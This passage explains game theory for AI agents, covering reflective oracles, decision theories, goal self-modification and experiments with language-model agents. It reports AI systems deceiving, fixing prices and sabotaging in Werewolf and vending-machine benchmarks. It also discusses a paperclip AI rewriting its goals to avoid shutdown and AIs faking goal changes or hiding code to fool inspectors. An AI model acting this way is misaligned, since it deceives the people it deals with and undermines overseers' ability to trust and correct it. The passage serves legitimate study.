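If every player's strategy is a program, a player could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's program. If the opponent does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

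In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that avoids the regress. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

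Letting the oracle answer randomly when a probability exactly equals the threshold prevents a version of the liar paradox. Leike and colleagues consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows a random answer. Some programs never output anything, and for these the oracle's answers divide the missing probability among the possible outputs, so the forecast probabilities add up to one for every program.

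Leike and colleagues use the set of strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, which includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. An agent whose prior covers this whole set can find its own best strategy with the oracle's help, so that strategy is also in the set, which makes the set a fixed point.

Ties show why an ordinary program wouldn't be enough. A program can estimate the values of two actions, *a* and *b*, more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal it may go on comparing them forever. Wyeth and colleagues get round this by putting the values on a scale from 0 to 1 and constructing a second program that outputs *a* with probability

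½ × (V(*a*) − V(*b*) + 1).

This value is above one half when *a* is better and below one half when *b* is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is above or below one half and acts on the answer. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random too.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that in repeated games where each player knows its own payoffs, Bayesian players with priors of this kind meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and so come close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

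If the agents don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent may avoid an action it believes could do permanent damage, and so never learn that the action is safe. They get convergence with agents that use *Thompson sampling* instead. Such an agent picks a possible environment at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one. They learn more because their decision rule sometimes makes them take risks that are unwise given their own beliefs.

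These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they rest on different assumptions. The new set doesn't meet Nachbar's third requirement, since it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can shadow. Foster and Young assume payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which Wyeth and colleagues don't allow. The oracle also affects the exact probabilities in the players' beliefs, enough to make heads and tails equal in value, so the exact tie that had zero probability in Foster and Young's game can occur in this one.

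### What the oracle adds to a goal

In the stag hunt from the discussion of equilibrium selection, hunting stag is worthwhile if the probability that the other hunter will hunt stag is above 3/4. Suppose each hunter is a program that queries a reflective oracle about whether the other's probability is above 3/4, then hunts stag if the answer is yes and hare if it is no. Three sets of answers are consistent. If the oracle always answers yes about both hunters, both hunt stag. If it always answers no, both hunt hare. If it answers yes about each hunter with probability 3/4, each hunts stag with a probability of exactly 3/4. These are the game's three equilibria. The programs and their goals are the same in all three, and only the oracle differs.

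If the two hunters consult different oracles, one of them may hunt stag alone, because each would be relying on answers that would have been right if the other had used the same oracle. To predict each other, the agents therefore need a prior over strategies and a shared choice among the consistent sets of answers, and their objectives supply neither. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see what could justify it. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

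No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that get as close as you like to the right answers, but you can't know how close they are at any point. Their program builds tables of answers. The *k*th table covers the first *k* questions, and the program checks it by running the machines those questions are about for *k* steps. A table that passes this check may fail a later one, when the machines run for longer. You can stop the search at any time and use the current table, but two agents that stopped at different points might get different answers to the same question. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical.

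### Playing against a near-copy

Agents that can predict each other may still act differently if they have different decision rules, as causal and evidential agents do in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy. The table gives one agent's payoffs in a version where defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of the earlier 4.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
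| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, even against an exact copy, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about its partner's, so its recommendation again depends on *m*, the chance that the two choices match. Cooperating is still worth 3*m*, but defecting is now worth 5 − 4*m*, so cooperating is better only when *m* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent), up from two thirds.

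| Chance of a match | Cooperating | Defecting | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Defect |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

A predictable partner is not enough to justify cooperating. Suppose the partner cooperates nine times in ten regardless of what the agent is like. The agent can predict the partner's choice with 90 per cent accuracy, but its own choice is no evidence about what the partner will do. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so both theories recommend defecting.

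Two causal twins can each correctly predict that the other will defect, and two evidential twins can each correctly predict that the other will cooperate. All four agents have the same payoffs and none is wrong about its partner, so a defender of the strict claim can't say, as she could with the coffee robots, that greater intelligence would remove the difference by correcting somebody's beliefs. She would have to argue that every sufficiently intelligent agent settles on the same decision theory.

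A causal theorist will reply that evidential agents confuse a sign of a good result with a way of getting it. People who carry umbrellas tend to have wet shoes, but leaving your umbrella at home won't keep your shoes dry. She holds that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's choice, and that defecting earns one or two points more whatever the copy does. She can accept that evidential twins get 3 each while causal twins get 1. In her view, the evidential twins do better because each has a cooperative partner, and either would have got 5 by defecting. Before the copy was made, she might well decide to become a cooperator, because that decision would affect what the copy did, but she would still see no reason to cooperate once the copy existed.

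The evidential theorist answers that nobody could have got that payoff of 5, since an exact copy would also have defected. The causal and evidential theorists disagree about what to hold fixed when an agent imagines choosing differently. The causal theorist holds the copy's choice fixed, while the evidential theorist lets it vary with the agent's own. The payoffs alone don't determine which of them is right.

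### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI has beliefs about its environment but treats its own strategy as separate from that environment. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents *decoupled*. They propose *embedded* agents, which have beliefs about whole *universes*. Each universe describes how the agent and everything else behave, so an embedded agent predicts its own actions along with other events. After each round, it updates its beliefs on what it did and what it saw.

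For example, an embedded agent about to play the prisoner's dilemma might assign 40 per cent probability to universes in which both players cooperate, 40 per cent to those in which both defect, and 10 per cent to each of the two mixed cases. Before it considers its own action, it thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it supposes that it will cooperate, it rules out the universes in which it defects, and the probability that its partner cooperates rises to 80 per cent. If it supposes that it will defect, that probability falls to 20 per cent. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates.

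If the agent had given each of the four universes a probability of 25 per cent, it could have learned nothing about its partner from its own action. Its expected payoff would have been 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an embedded agent behaves the same as a decoupled one if its initial beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about everything else.

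One player's choice doesn't cause the other's in any of these universes. The choices are connected only in the agent's beliefs, because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect such connections in reality. Agents may have a common origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours simple universes also assigns higher probability to similar agents, since describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing two different ones.

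Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle approach to give embedded agents a grain of truth about one another. They also prove that there is an alternative, a predictor that can make forecasts about programs that use it.

A causal version of the embedded agent could have the same goal and prior as the evidential one, but when planning, it would update its beliefs about the universe only on its observations, not on its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. They also say it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effects of intervening. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they won't persuade a causal theorist, who already agrees that such agents do well when they meet their copies.

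Whether embedded agents cooperate depends heavily on their priors. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the same prior. When both take the same action, each becomes more confident that they are copies, because two unrelated agents would be less likely to match. With these payoffs, each agent expects to do better by cooperating once it puts the probability that they are copies above one half.

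Suppose the two agents are exact copies, but each starts out only 10 per cent confident of this, and an unrelated agent would have an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. After one, two, three and four rounds of mutual defection, their confidence rises to about 18, 31, 47 and 64 per cent. They therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on. But if one unrelated agent in five would keep defecting forever against a defector, their confidence never gets above 36 per cent, and they never cooperate.

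Nash equilibrium doesn't describe such agents well, because it is defined by what an agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as one in which each agent's strategy is best by evidential standards, given its own beliefs about the universe, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that embedded agents in repeated games approach such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and never entirely rule out any action. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one account of how their strategies are related, which they use to work out what would happen if one of them did something it never actually does.

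Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose the shared account assigns probability 1 − ε to both agents cooperating and ε to both defecting, and let ε shrink towards zero. However small ε becomes, an agent considering defection concludes that the other would defect too, so it cooperates. Since neither ever defects, neither finds out whether that conclusion is true. If its partner were cooperating for unrelated reasons, the agent would see the same behaviour and would receive 3 when it could have received 5 by defecting.

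## When other agents' responses give reason to change one's own goal

In every game so far, the players' goals were fixed before play began, but a machine that can rewrite itself could also change its goal. Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, but he allowed some exceptions. An agent might care what form its utility function takes, or need a lot of resources to store it. The third exception depends on other agents. An agent might gain by adding a term to its utility function that makes it value revenge, even at a loss to itself, and then showing the new function to a possible attacker.

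### A taste for revenge

Suppose an attacker gains 2 from an attack and the victim loses 3. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses 4 and the victim loses another 1.

| | Attacker | Victim, by its original goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 2 | −3 |
| Attack with retaliation | −2 | −4 |

After an attack, a victim with its original goal gets −3 if it doesn't retaliate and −4 if it does, so it doesn't retaliate. An attacker that foresees this will attack, whatever the victim has threatened to do.

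Now suppose the victim gives itself a bonus of 1.5 for taking revenge. After an attack, retaliating is worth −4 + 1.5 = −2.5 to it, so it retaliates. Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect. If the attacker thinks the taste for revenge is real with probability *q*, it expects to gain

2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q*

by attacking, so it holds off when *q* is above 1/2. The victim then loses nothing. It is 3 points better off by its original goal, which gives revenge no value at all.

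The change can also backfire. If the attacker isn't convinced, or doesn't mind losing 4, the victim suffers the attack and then makes things worse for itself by retaliating. If an attack is otherwise certain, the victim's original goal favors the change only when the change has more than a one in four chance of deterring the attacker.

Macintosh (2022) discusses this kind of problem, the deterrence paradox, alongside the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In both, an agent may be able to gain only by committing to an action that would leave it worse off, because the commitment gives others evidence of what it will do. He argues that a theory of rational choice has to be plausible in such cases as well as in those where other agents' choices don't matter.

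### How a new goal can serve the old one

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop the idea at length. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what human minds can.) They expect three conditions to hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its utility function:

- It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
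- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

Miller and colleagues argue that a change of goal can meet the first condition, because the best behaviour by the old goal's standards may include the act of changing the goal. They imagine a villain who can scan your brain and will destroy everything you value unless you come to value something else. One might object that an agent could always keep its old goal and just behave in the way that suits the new one, but this villain won't be satisfied if you only act as if you had changed.

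The point is easier to see in a formula. Suppose an agent with utility function U considers adopting a new one, V. By its present standards, the change is worth

Σ P(*r* | V) × U(*r*, *a*ᵥ(*r*)),

where *r* is something other agents might do and *a*ᵥ(*r*) is how an agent with utility function V would reply. If nobody can observe the agent's goal, P(*r* | V) is the same for every V. The agent then can't do better than to keep U, because an agent with U always gives the reply that is best by U. This is the usual reason to expect agents to preserve their goals. When others can observe the goal, a change may improve what they do by more than it worsens the agent's replies. In the revenge example, the victim's reply to an attack costs it an extra point, but the attack never comes.

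Other agents respond partly to an agent's goal, so the goal affects the probabilities in the agent's calculation as well as the utilities.

Promises can fail for the same reason as threats. Miller and colleagues imagine programmers who worry that their paperclip-making AI will one day turn them into paperclips, and who consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared the off switch, and that the programmers probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would.

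An agent doesn't always gain by making itself more trustworthy. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it can't tell. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that's true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. An AI known to be a liar reveals nothing, so the attacker always raids its fields. If destruction of the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average and the liar loses 2.

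A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might even make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

### Handing the decision to someone else

Economists studied such manoeuvres in people and firms long before anyone applied them to AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people haggle over a house, the first to name a price and say the words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse that price. If they bargain by letter, both may commit before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Two AIs could make the same mistake. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that can't bear to receive less than $80 of a shared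 $100 will do well against an ordinary partner, but two such AIs will get nothing.

Schelling also showed that a player can gain by handing a decision to someone with different preferences. In one of his games, Column chooses I or II, and Row sees the choice and then picks i or ii. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff, then Column's, then an outsider's.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
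|---|---|---|
| Reply i | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Reply ii | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

Row would answer I with i and II with ii, so Column chooses II, which gives Column 5 and Row only 1. Now suppose Row irrevocably lets the outsider choose the reply. The outsider does better with i in either case, so Column would get 3 from I but only 2 from II. Column therefore chooses I, and Row gets 5, or 3 after paying the outsider 2. The outsider's reply would differ from Row's only if Column chose II, which Column no longer does. Similarly, a taste for revenge changes what a victim does only after an attack.

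Economists call this tactic *strategic delegation*. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009) applies it to a monopolist whose market another firm may enter. Once the rival has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, but would earn the most if the rival stayed out. Managers who would rather fight than maximise profit could therefore make the firm more profitable by deterring the rival from entering.

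Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when two competing firms both do this. Each owner cares only about profit but can reward a manager for a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's incentives and then choose how much to produce. In an invented example of their model, each unit costs 20 to make and sells for 80 minus the two firms' total output.

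| What the managers maximise | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 400 | 400 |
| A's gives profit a weight of 1/4 and revenue 3/4; B's maximises profit | 450 | 225 |
| Both give profit a weight of 2/5 and revenue 3/5 | 288 | 288 |

A manager who cares about revenue wants to produce more. In the second row, A's manager makes 30 units instead of 20, and B's manager responds by cutting production from 20 to 15. But B's owner can do the same. The third row is the equilibrium, in which neither owner can gain by changing only their own manager's incentives. Both firms earn less there than if neither owner had changed the incentives, much as in a prisoner's dilemma.

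If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd find that the owners do the opposite and reward managers for keeping sales low. These managers set high prices, which encourages rivals to raise theirs too. A monopolist has no rival to influence and so no strategic reason to distort its manager's incentives. So owners with the same goal may want managers who seek sales, avoid them, or care only about profit, depending on the competition. Rtischev (2012), in *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit*, treats such incentives as inherent in competition among a few profit-seeking firms.

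The analogy with self-modification is imperfect, because an owner who hires an aggressive manager still wants profit and can eventually write a new contract, though Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely do so. After a machine rewrites its own goal, there may be no one left who still holds the original one. That makes its commitment more convincing but a mistake harder to undo.

### Strong and weak orthogonality

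Miller and colleagues use these cases to argue against the *strong* reading of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment. They argue that a more intelligent agent will understand game theory better and so be more likely to see when it would benefit from having a different goal. They accept the *weak* reading, which holds that for more or less any such combination, there is some environment in which it is possible.

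How much a goal is likely to change depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent around doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, so it has no reason to change its goal. An AI that faces a few agents powerful enough to matter will probably make some changes. Goals are likely to change most when many AIs compete for scarce resources with the same technology, don't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind their neighbours.

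In that last environment, suppose random pairs of AIs play a game every day in which they can cooperate reliably only by showing that their utility functions favour it. The more weight an AI gives to influencing others this way, the more resources it earns. If many AIs can barely survive, those that keep much weight on paperclips will die out. Miller and colleagues compare this with perfect competition, in which rival firms compete away all their profits. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, so even their final goals would converge.

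They stress that this is only a possibility. The AIs might agree to limit the competition, for example, or there might be no single best utility function. In an invented example, two passive AIs share a resource and get 2 each, an aggressive AI takes all 4 from a passive one, and two aggressive AIs fight and lose 1 each. Aggressive AIs do better on average than passive ones while fewer than two thirds of the AIs are aggressive, and worse when more are, so the population settles at a mixture.

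Whether any of this refutes the strong thesis depends on what "compatible" means. Somebody could still build a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser in a crowded and dangerous environment, but the argument is that it wouldn't stay one for long. That doesn't refute the thesis if the thesis is about which minds can exist, but it is a serious objection if the thesis is meant to help predict which goals powerful AIs will have after years of dealing with one another.

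On his blog, Häggström (2020) describes the work as scrutiny of Omohundro and Bostrom's theory. The abstract says that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk. That seems right, because people can give an AI a reason to care about them only while they have some power over it, and an AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would never have that reason.

### Whether the change has to be real

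A victim would do better still if it could convince attackers that it valued revenge without actually valuing it. If a real change of goal deters the attacker nine times in ten, the victim's expected loss is 0.4. A victim that only pretends doesn't retaliate, so it loses 3 instead of 4 when the pretence fails. Pretending is therefore better if it works more than about 87 per cent of the time. The AI in the paperclip story considers pretending to care about its programmers and rejects the idea only because they would be too likely to catch it. A more intelligent AI might be better at pretending, and therefore less likely to really change its goal.

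Pretenders also undermine the strategy for agents that really want revenge. Suppose 30 agents in 100 want revenge and the other 70 only claim to. An attacker that can't distinguish them puts *q* at 0.3 and attacks them all, including the 30 that will retaliate. But if a test exposes two thirds of the pretenders, only about 23 remain alongside the 30. The attacker then puts *q* at about 0.56 for those 53 or so agents and leaves them alone. Even an imperfect test can therefore make it worthwhile to really change one's goal.

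Devising such a test may be difficult. Schelling points out that communicating a commitment takes evidence as well as words, since you can't prove you have a loaded gun just by saying so. Behaviour provides little evidence of a taste for revenge, because the taste shows only after an attack, and an effective deterrent makes attacks rarer. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Even then, an AI might hide a virus near its code that later restores its old goal, so an inspector would have to distinguish a lasting taste for revenge from a temporary one.

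An AI that opens its code to deter attackers also makes itself easier to coerce. The villain with the brain scanner can demand a change of values only because he can check that it has happened. A secret ballot protects voters from this kind of pressure because, as Schelling explains, a voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, and nobody gains by threatening her over it.

An agent can often make its threats credible without changing its goal. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to do this: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The victim could build a machine that retaliates automatically. It could also leave a deposit of 2 with a third party, which it would forfeit if it failed to retaliate. After an attack, it would then lose 5 by doing nothing and 4 by retaliating, so its original goal would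 give it reason to retaliate. A deposit has the same effect on its choice as a revenge bonus of the same size.

A deposit is only as reliable as the third party holding it. After an attack, the victim would want its money back without having to retaliate, and Schelling notes that such contracts work best when the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to give in. There might be nobody able to hold very powerful AIs to a contract. A contract also has to specify in advance what counts as an attack and as retaliation, whereas an agent that values revenge can work that out for itself. So changing one's goal makes most sense when enforcement is weak and future situations are hard to specify in advance.

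A good reputation can also make an AI's promises credible, but Miller and colleagues argue that reputation works less well when the AI can change its goals. Such an AI could break its word and then win back trust by visibly rewriting itself to value honesty. It would therefore have less to fear from a bad reputation, and others would rely on its reputation less.

### Which goal explains the strategy

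The conditional claim still holds, as long as it is clear which goal it refers to. Before the change, the victim's original goal, its beliefs about the attacker and its ability to visibly rewrite itself together determine that it should adopt a taste for revenge. After the change, the new goal determines that it should retaliate if attacked. One can also treat "adopt a taste for revenge, then act on it" as a single strategy, which is expected to serve the original goal better than the alternatives. But if the attack comes anyway, the victim retaliates, even though doing nothing would then serve the original goal better.

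An observer who knows only a machine's original goal may therefore predict its later behaviour wrongly. If a machine built to make paperclips gives up a thousand of them to punish a thief, it may have made a mistake, or it may have changed its goal years ago to discourage thieves.

It may also have kept its goal and adopted a different decision rule. An agent that always carries out the plan that looked best at the start would retaliate even if it didn't value revenge, and attackers who knew its rule would leave it alone. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters in cases such as blackmail, but leave the question aside.

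Several goal changes in a row can leave an agent with a goal very different from its original one. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh, by their shared goal, the loss of every paperclip. Both changes were rational by the goal the agent had at the time, yet the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

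The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by changing its goal the first time only on the condition that it would never accept another change that was bad for paperclips. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have to decide how much to trust an ally that still judged every new goal by its effect on paperclips.

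## What experiments on language-model agents show

The paperclip and thumbtack makers had exact utility functions, and each could check the other's, but nobody can find such a function written down in a language model. Experimenters instead give a model an objective by describing it in ordinary words in the model's instructions, called the *prompt*. A *language-model agent* is a model running inside a program that lets it act on its prompt over many steps, for example by sending emails or setting prices. Because prompts are easy to edit, researchers can test one model with different objectives, or different models with the same objective, and compare what they do.

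### One model with different objectives

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) used the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are Werewolves, who secretly eliminate someone each night. The rest belong to the village: four Villagers, a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. By day, the players debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half the surviving players.

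In ordinary games, every player's objective was for its own team to win. In the others, one player kept its role but had a different objective, either to stay alive whichever team won or to make its own team lose. Four models played, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, although some ordinary games counted towards more than one role.

The village won about 71 per cent of the ordinary games. When one villager cared only about surviving, the village's win rate fell by about 14 percentage points on average, but with 30 games per setting, few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Sabotage had a significant effect in every village role, and a Seer who sabotaged the village lowered its win rate by as much as 57 points.

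The Doctor's behaviour shows the change of objective most directly. The table gives the percentage of the time that the Doctor protected itself.

| Doctor's objective | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village wins | 5.7 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| The Doctor survives | 38.0 | 70.3 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| The village loses | 17.1 | 59.7 | 16.2 | 21.0 |

For every model, a Doctor told only to survive protected itself far more often than one told to help the village win. But the model also mattered, since Gemma's Doctor protected itself about three times as often as GPT-5 mini's when both were told only to survive.

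Fauchard and colleagues also studied the reasoning that the models wrote before they spoke. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used an algorithm to sort the passages into three groups without giving it the objectives. The groups largely matched the objectives. The main exception was the Werewolf, whose reasoning was hard to tell apart when its goal was to survive and when its goal was a team win. That makes sense, because a Werewolf can only last until the end if its team wins, so much the same play serves both goals.

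The match between groups and objectives is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the passages restate the objective. One player, for instance, wrote that its sole objective was survival. An algorithm could sort such passages correctly even if the strategies that followed were identical. The Doctor's choices and the votes don't have this problem, and the votes also changed markedly when a player wanted its own team to lose.

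The players' objectives were much harder to tell from their public statements. Seers that wanted to survive revealed their role or findings in 37 per cent of their statements, compared with 53 per cent for other Seers, but that difference only shows up over many games. Twice a day, the experimenters asked the other players whether anyone had an objective that didn't fit their role. More than 90 per cent of the time, they answered that nobody did.

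### One objective with different models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave different models the same objective. Their agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) as in the earlier game between near-copies. Every model received the same prompt, which included the probability that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximise its total score. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament, and those that scored badly lost them.

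Language models made nearly 32,000 decisions across seven tournaments and gave a written reason for each. Google's Gemini models exploited partners that cooperated and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile partners and did very badly as a result. Anthropic's Claude, which played only in the last tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperating after a partner had exploited it.

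Even a perfect player couldn't have worked out the best strategy from the objective and the payoffs alone. Suppose a partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects forever. The table shows what the agent can expect to earn, ignoring the 30-round cap on each match.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
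| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

But if the partner always defects, the best strategy is to always defect too, at any of these probabilities. The models may therefore have differed because they guessed differently about their partners.

Such a guess can go wrong, as in one of Gemini's explanations, which fits the objective in the prompt but is wrong about the other player. In a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini said it defected on the fourth move because its opponent had defected twice, cooperated once and seemed likely to defect again. The opponent was playing generous tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's previous move but forgives one defection in ten, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own. If Gemini had defected on the third move as well, it could expect about 5.6 more points by continuing to defect and about 9.3 by cooperating from then on.

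Payne and Alloui-Cros call these playing styles "strategic fingerprints" and report that they persisted across tournaments. They used small models, all since replaced, and ran each of the four main tournaments only once. They also set the randomness of the OpenAI and Claude agents' answers to a fixed value but left Gemini's at its default. This could account for some of the difference in playing style.

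Newer models differ too. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In an arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the latest models with earlier ones.

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct |
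|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected collusion about 30 times |

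Astra got the highest balance in the table without lying, so the objective didn't require the other models to lie. Astra might have earned even more by lying, though, so its result doesn't show that honesty increases earnings.

The two Claude models come from the same company but behaved in opposite ways when they had a chance to fix prices. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found a similar pattern in 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 arena games. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to fix prices or a false factual claim. Overall, 12.6 per cent of the emails met this definition, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent. The typical spread among one company's models was about 10 percentage points, while the companies'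 averages differed by only about 2. Some models sent as few as 21 emails, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but these results don't support the idea that each company's models share a distinctive style.

Open-ended objectives leave even more room for strategies to differ. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own real-world businesses and compete to make the most profit. Their ventures include Santa Picked Up, Rescheck Desk and Same Day Funeral Programs. No agent can examine every possible business, so agents with the same goal could choose different ones because they considered different ideas.

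### Prices that the profit goal doesn't determine

Pricing experiments are simpler than a year of running a business, and researchers can compare the results with a theoretical prediction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two equally patient agents repeatedly set prices. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about $1.47, while a monopolist would charge about $1.92. In one run, one agent opened at $5.00 and the other at $1.80, and both settled near $1.79 after about 75 rounds of trying different prices. Across ten runs, the average final price was $1.80, 22 per cent above the one-round equilibrium. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned stability and the need to avoid a price war.

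Profit-seeking alone doesn't determine the $1.80 price. A repeated game usually has many equilibria, and agents with the same goal could have stayed near $1.47 if they had expected each other to undercut. Since these agents were alike, the experiment also doesn't show what happens when different models interact. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues, which found that this kind of collusion weakens when the agents differ from one another as they would in real markets.

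Comparing different models fairly is hard, however. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) gave four companies' models the same prompt, past-price format and randomness setting, and told them to maximise a firm's cumulative profit over the long run. Their average output still ranged from 73 to 112 tokens, or word fragments, per decision. The conditional claim requires equal computing power, which using the same prompt doesn't guarantee.

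The vending-machine games show how much a pricing decision can depend on predicting rivals. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed in one arena game that nobody should sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, against a wholesale cost of $1.50. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to penalize Opus.

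Suppose three machines have agreed to charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, and customers always buy from the cheapest. A machine that keeps to the agreement earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, or about 22 cents per customer in the market. If it charges $2.14, it earns 64 cents from every customer until its rivals react. If they only match the new price, all three share the customers again and earn almost as much as before, so cheating is worthwhile. If they start a price war that takes the price down to $1.60, each machine earns only about 3 cents per customer in the market, and in a long enough war the cheating machine would lose more than it gained. An agent that wants only money therefore has to predict how its rivals will react, and it can't work that out from the instruction to make money.

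### The same agents in different circumstances

An agent that changes its behaviour with its circumstances may still be following one strategy, like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine. But the change can show what the strategy responds to, and sometimes that the agent cares about something its prompt doesn't mention.

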